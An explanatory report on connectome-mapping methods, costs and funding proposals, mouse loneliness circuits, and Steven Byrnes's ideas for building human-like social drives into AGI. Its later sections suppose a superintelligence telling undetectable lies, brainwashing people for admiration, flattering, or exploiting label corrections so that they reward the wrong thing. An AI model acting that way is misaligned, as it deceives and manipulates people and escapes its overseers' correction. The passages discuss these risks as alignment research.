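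*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) introduced LICONN, the first method to expand brain tissue well enough to trace every neuron in a piece of it. One gel expands the slice about fourfold, a second stops it from shrinking back, and a third swells it again, to about 16 times its original length, width and depth. A dye that sticks to all proteins makes every cell visible. At that scale, a half-cubic-centimetre mouse brain would become nearly two litres of gel.

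They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 285 days to image a cubic millimetre and 390 years to image a mouse brain, compared with the 100 microscope-years in Wellcome's plan for electron microscopy. But light microscopes are much cheaper, so a laboratory could buy more of them. Payne also expects newer designs to match the speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

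Tavakoli and colleagues also tested how well people can follow an axon in these images. They used mice in which some neurons make a fluorescent protein, hid that signal from two trained tracers, and asked them to follow 37 stretches of axon totalling 0.88 millimetres. The tracers agreed on a wrong path once. This is a good result for a small sample, but at that rate, tracing an axon for ten millimetres across the brain would produce about 11 such mistakes.

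E11 Bio's method, PRISM, aims to prevent these mistakes by giving each neuron a molecular barcode. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues inject a living mouse's brain with a mixture of harmless viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 slightly different proteins. The viruses infect neurons at random, so neighbouring neurons usually make different sets of proteins, which spread throughout each cell.

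The researchers later slice the brain, expand the slices fivefold and stain them in seven rounds, using antibodies that each make one protein glow. Suppose one neuron has proteins 2, 7 and 11, and its neighbour has 4, 7 and 16. If the software finds pieces of axon with 2, 7 and 11 on both sides of a damaged patch, it can join them without tracing the axon through the patch.

With 18 proteins, there are 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes, not counting the empty one. But most neurons in the experiment made only three to six of the proteins, and only about 31,000 barcodes have that many. If a mouse's 70 million neurons shared those barcodes equally, each barcode would belong to more than 2,000 neurons. This is a problem only where two neurons with the same barcode come close together, but that would happen often over a whole brain. Payne and colleagues want to double the number of proteins,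 which would allow billions of combinations.

They tested PRISM on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. With the barcodes, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error. This result applies only to neurons the viruses had labelled. To map every connection, they would have to combine the barcodes with a stain that shows all the cells, such as the one in LICONN. They list this as a future step.

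Expansion microscopy also suits research on drives because researchers can stain the same tissue for particular molecules. A single experiment could therefore show the wiring, the cell types and perhaps some of the neuropeptides. Electron microscopy shows little of this molecular detail, so researchers usually have to match its images with separate light microscope images.

### What researchers have mapped so far

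By late 2026, researchers had complete connectomes of a few very small animals and pieces of mammalian brain no larger than a grain of sand.

| Tissue | Method | Extent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | Electron | 166,000 neurons | Complete and proofread |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | Electron | Whole brain | Proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | Electron | About 1 mm³ | Partly proofread |
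| Human cortex | Electron | About 1 mm³, 57,000 cells | Partly proofread |
| Mouse hippocampus (PRISM) | Light | 0.01 mm³ | Labelled neurons only |
| Mouse cortex (LICONN) | Light | 0.001 mm³ | Demonstration |

Google and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus published the newest map, of a male fly, in September 2026 after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Researchers can compare it with earlier maps of female flies to see which circuits for courtship and aggression differ. IFP wants to do this kind of work on a larger scale in mammals.

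No one has published a synapse-level map of a mammal's hypothalamus or brainstem on the scale of existing maps of the cortex. The closest substitute is the zebrafish, a vertebrate whose whole-brain map includes both regions. Google and Harvard have linked the zebrafish's wiring to molecular cell types. But larval zebrafish don't care for young or form pair bonds, so studying their circuits may teach us more about hunger and fear than about affection.

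Google also helped map part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electricity. The mapped circuit learns to predict what the fish will sense, so this brainstem map covers learning rather than drives.

Other researchers have traced the axons of 7,180 single neurons from the mouse hypothalamus, all belonging to types that make particular neuropeptides. They used light microscopes at much lower magnification. Their data show which regions each neuron reaches, but not which cells it connects to.

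The US government has been funding larger maps through BRAIN CONNECTS, an NIH programme that began in 2023 with 11 grants. Two Harvard-led teams planned to map ten cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus and its surroundings, ten times the largest volume mapped so far. Both teams lost their grants in the government's 2025 cuts to Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The grants had provided more than $4 million in the previous year. Google, a partner that takes no NIH money for the work, still listed a map of part of the mouse brain among its projects in September 2026, so the work seems to have continued in some form.

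The Allen Institute has a separate grant to map another ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The institute received $5.6 million in 2024, and the grant runs until August 2028, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* record. NIH has also invited new proposals, due in February 2027, and expects the programme to last ten years, according to its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

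### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Marblestone and Payne published their proposal, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, in August 2025. They want Congress to add $30 million a year for five years to the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. About $50 million of the $150 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage. The other $100 million would cover staff, chemicals, cloud computing and maintaining the data.

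The money would go to a Focused Research Organization, a kind of non-profit startup that hires full-time engineers to build one thing and then closes or hands over its equipment. IFP argues that academic laboratories can't keep dozens of engineers working on a single goal for five years, because their researchers need grants and tenure, and that companies won't pay for a map that everyone can use for free.

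The five brains come from four species. Two are from laboratory mice, one male and one female. IFP gives no separate reason for choosing mice, but neuroscientists already have detailed cell atlases and genetic tools for them. The prairie vole forms monogamous pairs, in extreme contrast to the mouse. The tree shrew is more closely related to primates than the other species are, and is highly territorial. The naked mole-rat lives in colonies where most members help to raise a queen's young, so its brain may produce cooperation in a different way. Neuroscientists could compare the five brains to look for circuits that all these animals share and circuits that differ along with their social lives.

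| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes, test tissue preparation and release images of about 10 mm³ |
| 2 | Finish the male mouse connectome, with the main neurotransmitters and cell types marked |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that AI laboratories can query |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public hackathon to search for steering circuits |
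| 5 | Finalise the data, open the facility to outside users and plan medical and computing uses with federal agencies |

The schedule doesn't set aside a year for mapping the female mouse. A more serious problem is that it includes only one animal of each kind. If the vole's wiring differs from the mouse's, the difference might explain pair bonding, or it might only be a difference between two individuals. Neuroscientists could roughly estimate ordinary variation by comparing the two mice in parts of the brain where they expect them to be alike, but they would have no second vole to check.

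The schedule is also much faster than E11 Bio's own. In his 2024 roadmap, Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year. At that rate, it would take three years to get from the hundredth of a cubic millimetre in the PRISM experiment to ten cubic millimetres, and nearly five to reach a mouse brain. The initiative would reach ten cubic millimetres in one year and a mouse brain in two. More money would help, since imaging speed depends partly on the number of microscopes, but it won't necessarily solve the remaining problems in chemistry and software on time.

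Payne's and Marblestone's interests in the plan are linked, because Payne's E11 Bio is an offshoot of Marblestone's Convergent Research. They describe the proposed organisation as a "sibling" of E11 Bio. People who have spent years on a technology often know best what it can do, but Congress would need someone else to check the costs.

IFP still presents the initiative as an idea that needs people to build it, and there is no public sign that anyone, including Congress, has funded it. E11 Bio's website shows no larger map, and its home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still features the same piece of hippocampus.

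### Is $30 million per brain realistic?

IFP says a mouse connectome could soon cost "nearer to $30 million", and later brains even less. The initiative's $150 million budget, which includes equipment, also comes to $30 million when divided by five.

However, this average treats all the brains as mouse-sized. A mouse brain weighs a bit less than half a gram, while a tree shrew's weighs roughly three grams. At the same price per cubic millimetre as the mouse's, a tree shrew's brain would cost about $180 million to map, more than the whole programme. To stay within its budget, the initiative would have to map the tree shrew's brain for much less per cubic millimetre, or map only part of it.

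The estimates for a single mouse brain also differ enormously. The table below divides each by 500 to give a cost per cubic millimetre. Wellcome's proofreading estimate implies that a person-year costs between $70,000 and $210,000. The fourth row applies those rates to the 3,600 person-years implied by Google's figures.

| Step | Whole mouse brain | Per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging (Wellcome, 2023) | $200–300 million | $0.4–0.6 million |
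| Aligning and tracing by computer (Payne, 2024) | $800 million | $1.6 million |
| Proofreading (Wellcome, 2023) | $7–21 billion | $14–42 million |
| Proofreading (from Google's figures, 2026) | $250–750 million | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Everything (IFP, 2025) | $30 million | $0.06 million |

Mapping a mouse brain would cost at least $8 billion using Wellcome's figure for proofreading, more than 250 times IFP's price. It would cost $1.25 billion to $1.85 billion using Google's figure, or 40 to 60 times IFP's price. Even if proofreading were free, imaging with electron microscopes would cost several times IFP's entire budget for a brain. IFP's price therefore depends on replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes and on tracing that needs almost no correction.

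IFP's $30 million would pay for 70 million mouse neurons at about 43 cents each, far less than completed projects have cost per neuron. Balwit puts the cost of the 2024 fruit fly connectome at more than $40 million, about 95 percent of it for proofreading. That is about $290 for each of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* gives about $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome. The price would have to fall from the zebrafish figure by a factor of more than 200, and perhaps further, because a mouse neuron usually has far more wiring to trace than a larval zebrafish neuron.

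The cost per neuron has already fallen 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, though that took about four decades. E11 Bio earlier set a public target of mapping a first mouse brain for $100 million within five years, according to Balwit, whose reporting Convergent Research supported. Payne thinks later brains might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps only $10 million. No one has yet achieved these costs. Wellcome was more cautious and recommended aiming for a mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038.

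### Mapping only the hypothalamus

A funder who cares mainly about drives could start with a smaller piece. At IFP's price of $60,000 per cubic millimetre, volume is all that matters once the equipment is running:

cost = fixed costs + volume × $60,000

The mouse hypothalamus has a volume of roughly 10 cubic millimetres, so mapping it would cost about $600,000 plus much larger fixed costs. A new organisation would first have to buy microscopes, hire engineers and perfect the staining, and IFP's plan includes $50 million for equipment alone. Only someone who could use a facility once it was built, such as the one IFP wants to open to outside users in the fifth year, could map the hypothalamus for about $600,000.

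The hypothalamus is also small enough that a funder might not have to wait for costs to fall as far as IFP hopes. At the table's prices for electron microscopy and the lower estimate for proofreading, mapping ten cubic millimetres would cost between $25 million and $37 million, about what IFP hopes to pay for a whole mouse brain. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that methods that have worked on one cubic millimetre will also work on ten. But it depends much less on future breakthroughs than IFP's price does, and both the Harvard teams and the Allen Institute planned maps of this size. IFP's first-year pilot would also be about this size, so the initiative could use it to map the hypothalamus and produce something useful even if later milestones slipped.

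Byrnes would most like to have a map of the human hypothalamus, but it would be harder to make than a mouse map. Estimates of the human hypothalamus's volume range from about 1,000 to 4,000 cubic millimetres, depending on where anatomists draw its edges, so it is as large as two to eight whole mouse brains. Mapping it would cost $60 million to $240 million at IFP's price, and at least $2.5 billion at the current electron microscopy price. PRISM's barcodes would not help much, because the viruses have to infect living neurons, which then need time to make the proteins, and nobody is going to inject the viruses into a living person's brain to map it later. Researchers would have to trace donated human brains without barcodes, which would require more proofreading.

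### What a partial map cuts off

A partial map costs less than a map of the whole brain, but it leaves out some of the connections a drive circuit depends on. Suppose researchers cut out a mouse's hypothalamus, map every synapse in it, and find a neuron that receives signals through 3,000 synapses. They can trace the incoming axons back to their cells if those cells are in the hypothalamus, but can trace the others only to the cut edge of the tissue. The wiring alone would not show whether one of those cut axons came from, say, the cortex, the amygdala or the brainstem.

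The same thing happens to outgoing signals. A neuron that makes company rewarding probably has to influence the dopamine neurons in the midbrain, directly or through other cells. Its axon would leave the block and disappear from the map. Researchers would have a detailed map of how the hypothalamus processes its signals, but they couldn't tell from it which outputs act as rewards and which raise body temperature.

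MICrONS has the same limitation. Its volume was large enough to contain all the dendrites of a typical cortical neuron, but many axons enter or leave it. This matters less for the visual cortex, where neurons make many of their connections locally and neighbouring pieces have similar wiring. The hypothalamus exists largely to influence other parts of the brain and body, and its neighbouring pieces contain different circuits.

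A map of a single region would miss even more of the connections of some brainstem neurons. The locus coeruleus is a tiny cluster in the brainstem whose neurons send axons through much of the brain. The Allen Institute's *Out of the blue* describes a neuron there that is the longest brain cell anyone has measured in a mouse. A map of the locus coeruleus alone would include that neuron's cell body but almost none of its connections.

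Researchers can recover some of the missing information from existing tracings of 7,180 hypothalamic neurons, which show where particular types of neuron usually send their axons. Someone who recognised a neuron's type in the partial map could then make a good guess about its destination. This wouldn't establish where an individual cell connects, because two neurons of the same type may have different targets.

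They could also map a larger block that includes the hypothalamus, the whole brainstem and the tissue between them. If this came to a quarter of the mouse brain, it would cost $7.5 million at IFP's price, before fixed costs. The block would keep the path from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons intact, but cutting it out would still sever the axons that come from the cortex. Those cuts would matter especially for social drives, because in Byrnes's model learned ideas about other individuals must somehow reach the innate circuits.

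Researchers might eventually use barcodes to match an axon in the midbrain to its cell body in the hypothalamus without tracing the axon through the tissue in between. Payne and colleagues have already used barcodes to match pieces of neurons across small gaps, but their sample was a fraction of a millimetre across. Matching over longer distances would require enough different barcodes that two neurons rarely shared one, and the 18 proteins do not yet provide that many.

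## From a circuit map to a reward function

Engineers could not put even a complete map of the hypothalamus and its connections directly into a machine. Researchers would first have to pick out a circuit that might produce a drive, switch it on and off in living animals, and work out what it computes. They would then have to check that people have a similar circuit, write the computation as code, and test the code in a system that learns. Neuroscientists have recently completed the early steps for one social drive in mice, the need for company.

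### How a mouse gets lonely

*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. The researchers separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage and kept each one alone for up to five days. They then reunited the mice for ten minutes and measured how long they interacted. They used females because males that have been alone tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse, which would have confounded the results.

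The longer the mice had been apart, up to five days, the more time they spent together afterwards. An hour of company was enough to remove the effect. The isolated mice were no more anxious than other mice and no more interested in objects, so they apparently wanted company in particular. All six strains showed the effect, but its strength varied a lot. Liu and colleagues did most of their later experiments on FVB, the strain with the strongest response.

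To find the neurons responsible, they implanted tiny lenses and watched the medial preoptic nucleus, in the part of the hypothalamus where Cao and colleagues studied attacks on pups. Some neurons were active while a mouse was alone, went quiet when her sister returned, and started again when the sister left. The more active these "isolation neurons" were, the more company the mouse sought later. A separate group, the "reunion neurons", did the opposite. Food, pups, unfamiliar females and being held up by the tail did not have the same effects on either group.

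Liu and colleagues then used light to control the neurons. Switching on the isolation neurons of mice that lived in groups made them seek out others as if they had been isolated. Stimulating the neurons before mice met made them spend more time together afterwards, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Switching off the same neurons in isolated mice made them less sociable. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light switched on their isolation neurons, so this activity is evidently unpleasant.

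Switching on the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less company, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. Most of these neurons are inhibitory and connect directly to the isolation neurons, which would explain how company ends loneliness. Switching off the reunion neurons should have kept the mice wanting company for longer, but it made no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the neurons, or that mice have another way of becoming satisfied. Most of their tests used ten mice or fewer.

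They also found that a mouse uses touch to tell whether she is alone. A mouse that could hear and smell her sisters through a perforated divider, but could not touch them, became as lonely as one in a separate cage. Blind mice responded as strongly as sighted ones. Isolated FVB mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, and after running through the cloth tunnel 30 times they wanted less company. The cloth quietened more than 90 percent of the observed isolation neurons and excited about 35 percent of the reunion neurons.

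### What a programmer would still need

An engineer could start to copy this drive by representing the need for company as a single number. It could rise by one point for every hour alone, stop at 120 after five days, and fall to zero after an hour of contact. These timings roughly match those in mice, though the real curves are probably not straight lines.

The engineer would also have to decide how the need produces reward. The machine could lose points every hour in proportion to its need, gain points only when the need falls, or gain points when the need falls and lose the same number when it rises. The last rule is common in homeostatic reinforcement learning, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to bodily needs and, more tentatively, to social ones.

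The table compares two machines over 121 hours. One never leaves its companions, and the other leaves for the first 120 hours and returns for the last hour.

| Reward rule | Total if it stays | Total if it leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lose points for the current need | 0 | −7,260 |
| Gain points when the need falls | 0 | +120 |
| Gain when it falls, lose when it rises | 0 | 0 |

The first rule would make the machine try hard to prevent a separation. The second would make it keep leaving its companions to earn points for coming back. The third would give it no preference between staying and leaving to come back, if it valued later points as much as earlier ones.

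The mouse experiments show that one signal is unpleasant and the other pleasant. This fits either the third rule or a mixture of the first two, so the experiments do not show which rule is right. They also do not measure how unpleasant or pleasant the signals are. The evidence for a link to learning is also incomplete. The reunion neurons send many axons to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rises in part of the striatum when mice meet again. Liu and colleagues presume that the reunion neurons help cause this rise, but they did not test this directly.

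A machine with several drives would also need a way to weigh them against each other. In mice, the axons that run from the isolation neurons to the arcuate nucleus suppress eating, so loneliness and hunger interact, but nobody has measured how many hours alone are as bad as a day without food. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, use Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to explain why the weighting matters. They expect that one law would dominate the other two if a programmer gave each law a weight and added them up.

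The findings may not apply even to all mice. Another commonly used strain, C57, has both groups of neurons but showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) reported in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effects of isolation depend on sex and context.

Nobody can repeat these experiments on healthy people, because they involve putting viruses and optical equipment into the brain. Researchers could look in a human cell atlas for neurons that use the same genes. But some human cell types have no mouse counterpart, and even a matching cell could function differently.

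The larger problem for AI safety is that loneliness makes a mouse want her sister's company without making her care how her sister feels. Soft cloth also partly satisfies the drive. Byrnes cites the study in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) and lists loneliness among the drives he sees no use for in alignment. He is mainly interested in compassion and the wish for approval, and he can only guess where in the brain their circuits are.

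### Responding to things nobody is born knowing

Compassion is harder to write as code than loneliness because no sense organ detects it. A physical need can take one line. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives a navigating machine a drive modelled on the hypothalamus:

drive = w₁ × (1 − battery level) + w₂ × time pressure

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each need matters. The formula works because a machine can read its own battery gauge, just as a mouse's brain gets signals from her skin when another mouse touches her. But neither the machine nor the mouse has a sensor that detects whether a friend is disappointed.

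Byrnes thinks the brain faces the same difficulty, because evolution could not build in knowledge of which neurons in the cortex would come to represent a friend. He compares learned concepts to unlabelled entries in a huge table, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Marblestone's example in Asterisk is that he will feel ashamed if he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although no innate circuit contains the concept of a scientist. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general version of this the symbol grounding problem.

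Byrnes's proposed solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) begins with crude innate detectors. Suppose one of them responds to anything that looks like a scuttling spider by making a person jittery. Another part of the brain learns to predict that reaction from the cortex's activity at the time. Eventually the prediction can set off the reaction by itself, so the person becomes jittery on hearing that there is a spider behind them, even though the innate circuit still can't interpret the word "spider".

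For this to work, the brain has to learn from the right thoughts. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, they should not become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the innate circuit forces attention onto the spider and lets the predictor learn only while attention is on it.

Recognizing other people's feelings takes an extra step. A predictor first learns from a person's own experience which patterns in the cortex go with feeling pleased or hurt. If a friend, Zoe, then walks in looking miserable, innate detectors for faces and voices signal that another person is present. For a fraction of a second the brain stops attending to its own body, so the feelings the cortex represents at that moment are mostly the ones it associates with Zoe. The predictor responds as usual, but the innate circuit now treats the predictor's output as Zoe's feeling.

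Byrnes calls the next part the "compassion / spite circuit". As a simplified formula, it would be:

reward = friendliness × apparent pleasure × importance

Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If Zoe is a friend (+1), seems to be in pain (−3) and matters a good deal (2), the reward is −6, so her pain is unpleasant to see. If she is an enemy (−1), the reward is +6, and her pain is enjoyable.

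Byrnes thinks the same circuit also creates the wish for approval. When Zoe looks someone in the eye, that person's detectors respond strongly, and she is usually thinking about them. So they are often rewarded for her pleasure when she is pleased with *them*, and they learn to want her approval.

He is confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the brief simulation of another person's feelings. He calls the specific social drives much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the signal for another person's presence comes from the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, which is also where Liu and colleagues found their neurons. But the reunion neurons are a poor match for this signal, because an unfamiliar female did not affect them the way a returning sister did.

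There is better evidence for the general idea than for this circuit. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. The bird could not have inherited a memory of that particular song, so its brain must be able to calculate reward from something it has learned. According to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate.

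The evidence for compassion itself is weaker. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it, but Byrnes admits that they might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. That would require only an innate sound detector, with no simulation of the other rat's feelings.

### Are data the bottleneck?

More money for mapping would help with some of the work between a circuit and a reward function much more than with the rest.

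| Step | Progress on loneliness | Would more maps speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate circuit | Yes, in mice | Yes, by listing cell types and connections |
| Switch it on and off | Yes, in mice | A little, by providing genes to target |
| Infer what it computes | Partly | Somewhat, by ruling out some explanations |
| Check that people have it | No | Yes, but human maps cost far more |
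| Write it as code | No | Very little |
| Test it in a learning system | No | No |

Liu and colleagues used an existing cell atlas of the preoptic region to identify their two groups of neurons. They had no connectome, so they used viruses to trace each group's connections separately. A connectome would have given them a list of connections to start from. Byrnes suggests finding the signal for another person's presence by locating an innate face detector, seeing which neurons it connects to, and testing them one at a time. A map could list those neurons, but someone would still have to test them.

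Marblestone makes a similar case for better maps in Asterisk, writing that without a more unified map of the brain, testing Byrnes's ideas would be "something of a fishing expedition". He expects that even with several large mapping projects and new research groups, getting results would take more than a few years.

Byrnes's choices are mixed evidence. In December 2025, he wrote that he had begun the year sensing "diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience". He had just published his account of social instincts, so he turned to working out how to use it in a machine. He found this much harder and compared it to wading through waist-deep mud.

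Yet when he revised his introductory series in January 2026, he still gave reverse-engineering human social instincts five stars out of five. He gave three stars to checking his own claims about neuroscience, and four to designing reward functions, or five if the designs were relevant to alignment.

These statements are compatible. Byrnes has no laboratory and works from published papers, so he could run out of useful ones while the questions remained important. In that case, new data would help. But he may also have learned enough neuroscience to discover that the harder problem is how to use it, which a connectome would not solve.

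His later work gives some support to both readings. In the July notes, he says that a full model of human emotions could "maybe" come from a complete human connectome and a great deal of interpretation, and that interpretation gets harder with less data. But for his next project, he chose to study existing research on personality to learn how genetic differences lead some adults to become honest or considerate and others not. He could not learn much about this from the IFP programme, because it would map only one or two animals of each species.

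There is also a lot of unfinished work that needs no new data. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes offers readers neuroscience problems that he is unlikely to get to soon and that they could work on as a hobby, without a laboratory. A modest grant for this kind of work could be useful whether or not anyone funds a connectome.

Engineers might also be able to avoid copying part of the brain. According to the July notes, a brain-like AGI with human-like social drives would need internal labels for human emotions, a tendency to pay attention to people, and rewards that depend on how those people seem to feel. Byrnes expects that ordinary software could detect faces and voices. To get the emotion labels, he leans towards letting the AI watch many videos of people, then looking inside it for the concepts it has formed and labelling them.

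None of this requires finding the human face detector, though Byrnes thinks a detailed model of human emotions would make the labelling easier. Without ongoing correction, the labels may no longer mean what they used to as the AI learns more about the world. But if programmers keep correcting them, a clever AI may find situations in which the corrections reward the wrong thing.

The finished code is cheap to test in small simulations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* mentions work by Yoshida and Man on whether artificial agents become helpful if they keep track of each other's needs. But a simulation can give one agent another's hunger as a number, which avoids the symbol grounding problem. Testing a weak agent in a simple world also can't show how the same drive would affect a machine much more powerful than the people around it.

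### Would human drives make a machine safe?

Byrnes has doubts about the whole approach. In December 2025, his biggest concern was that human social instincts may work well only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the agent runs, not only during training. An AGI could think far faster than people and might soon have nothing to fear from them.

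In the July notes, Byrnes argues both sides through an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could invent lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would never have this thought. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Some try to live up to the standards of a fictional character, and they gain nothing by manipulating someone who does not exist. Byrnes will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right, which suggests that he is protecting his self-image as an honest person rather than trying to please others. He concludes that such pride could survive a large imbalance of power, but "it's not automatic".

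He would copy only some human drives, keeping sympathy and the wish for approval but leaving out pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. In the formula above, a programmer could leave out the last two by never letting friendliness become negative. However, an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in people, because in his account we understand other people's feelings through our own. He thinks it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

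Each drive Byrnes would keep is dangerous on its own. An AI with only sympathy might try to maximize pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. One that mainly wanted approval could become a flatterer. He hopes that each drive would restrain the other, so that an AI that wanted people to be happy would also be proud of respecting their wishes. He argues that there must be some strength at which sympathy matters without overwhelming everything else, but he does not know what it is.

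The AI would also have to apply its sympathy to the right things. Isolated mice accept cloth as a partial substitute for their sisters. An AI with crude detectors might make a similar mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or it might have no sympathy for some people. Humans do this too, and Byrnes thinks one reason is that ignoring someone's suffering is more comfortable than sharing it.

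His favourite design is an AI that hates being confused, loves working things out and takes pride in telling people the truth, even when they do not want to hear it. He bases it partly on his own temperament. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

### Choosing among drives

Mineault and colleagues also want engineers to be selective. They propose inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural activity together, then screening the results. Engineers could give an AI the drives that help people cooperate and leave out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. Marblestone and Payne co-wrote the roadmap, so it is not independent support for the mapping proposal, though mapping is only one of the methods it recommends.

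The roadmap suggests mapping the connections that lead to dopamine neurons, including those from the cortex, to see where learned rewards come from. This would have to start in flies and mice, where researchers have the best tools.

Another method works backwards from dopamine, by rearranging the temporal-difference equation to give the reward:

r = error + V(now) − V(next)

If the dopamine signal shows an error of 2, and the animal's expected future reward fell from 5 to 4, the reward was 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. But if the animal had really expected 6 at the start, the reward was 4. Researchers would need a good independent estimate of what the animal expected. They would also have to account for how dopamine neurons differ from one another and how their signals change with hunger and other internal states.

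The third method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what an animal finds rewarding from what it chooses to do. But many different rewards can explain the same choice. A mouse that huddles with her sister might want touch, warmth or shelter. To separate these, Liu and colleagues needed an experiment with a cloth tunnel and a bare one. Isolated mice entered the cloth tunnel more often than the bare one but stayed in it no longer than mice from groups did, which suggests that they wanted the touch. The method also works best in small, simple settings and assumes that the animal chooses fairly rationally.

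Combining the three could help, because each can rule out explanations that the others allow. If either touch or warmth could explain a mouse's choices, but only touch-sensitive neurons connect to the reward circuit, touch is the better explanation. Mineault and colleagues think that too few researchers have tried this, and that most human studies use artificial tasks, such as gambling games, that reveal little about innate drives.

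They acknowledge that a similar effort in the cortex has gone badly. Researchers have spent years training artificial networks on different goals and checking which ones resemble the brain. For vision, the similarity scores have barely improved in six years. For language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in people listening to English podcasts. Those people did not know German, so a good match evidently does not show that the brain has the same goal as the network.

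Selecting drives could also be harder than the roadmap implies. The roadmap lists sycophancy as something to discard, but Byrnes thinks the wish for approval can produce both flattery and sincere pride in being honest. He also thinks compassion and the wish for approval come from the same circuit. If he is right, an engineer could not remove sycophancy by deleting a drive, and would instead have to control whose approval the AI wants and what it learns to be proud of.

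## Whether the research would also speed up AI capabilities

Engineers would need to know how innate circuits train the rest of the brain in order to choose among drives, and a company that cared only about performance would also want that knowledge. Such a company could benefit from findings about the cortex, tools developed for the maps, or the reward signals themselves.

### What a map of the cortex shows about learning

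Byrnes expects better wiring maps to help only slightly in explaining how the cortex learns. He compares the cortex to an artificial neural network, in which training sets the strength of every connection. Someone who copied those strengths would have a record of what the network had learned, but only indirect clues about the program that trained it. He thinks a map of the cortex would likewise mostly record what it had learned. In the hypothalamus, evolution arranged most of the connections, so the wiring is much closer to the program itself.

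A small calculation shows why the training program is hard to recover. Suppose a synapse could change by either of these rules:

change = 0.1 × x × y

change = 0.1 × x × e

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and e is an error signal from elsewhere. If both neurons are active three times (x = y = 1), the first rule, which neuroscientists call Hebbian, strengthens the synapse by 0.3. If the sender is active three times while the errors are 2, 2 and −1, the error rule also strengthens it by 0.3, so a map made afterwards would look the same in both cases.

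Neuroscientists have tried to get around this by comparing synapses with the same history. When an axon connects to the same neuron twice, both synapses have the same sender and receiver, so a Hebbian rule should leave them about the same size. In mouse cortex, such pairs do match in size more closely than chance would explain. But an error rule would also make them match if the same error reached both.

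The 2025 results from MICrONS, the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, are ambiguous in a similar way. The researchers recorded how neurons responded to videos before they mapped the wiring, and found that neurons with similar visual preferences were more likely to connect. Hebbian learning would produce this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in artificial networks that the researchers had trained on a simple image task. There is no public sign that anyone has built a better learning algorithm from the MICrONS data. This is mild evidence for Byrnes's view, though a company that had built one might not disclose it.

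In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel asked Marblestone why a connectome, a map of the brain's connections, would reveal its learning algorithm, when engineers can see every number in a language model and still struggle to explain it. Marblestone replied that he does not need to know how the cortex represents any particular thing, but wants to know which general kind of algorithm it uses and whether its learning rules are local or global. AI research has supplied a list of candidates, and he thinks a connectome would add a "huge number of additional constraints" for choosing among them.

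For example, the error rule above needs a pathway that carries the error to the synapse, and a whole-brain map would show which pathways exist. MICrONS could not show this well because many long axons leave the small volume it mapped. Researchers might therefore learn more about how the brain learns from one whole mouse brain than from 500 separate cubic millimetres of tissue.

Byrnes answers that little is left to find. Researchers have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and its local circuits repeat so often that a small laboratory can study one in detail without mapping the rest. Cell atlases already list most of the receptors. This argument is persuasive for local circuits but less so for long-range connections, which researchers have mostly traced one pathway at a time.

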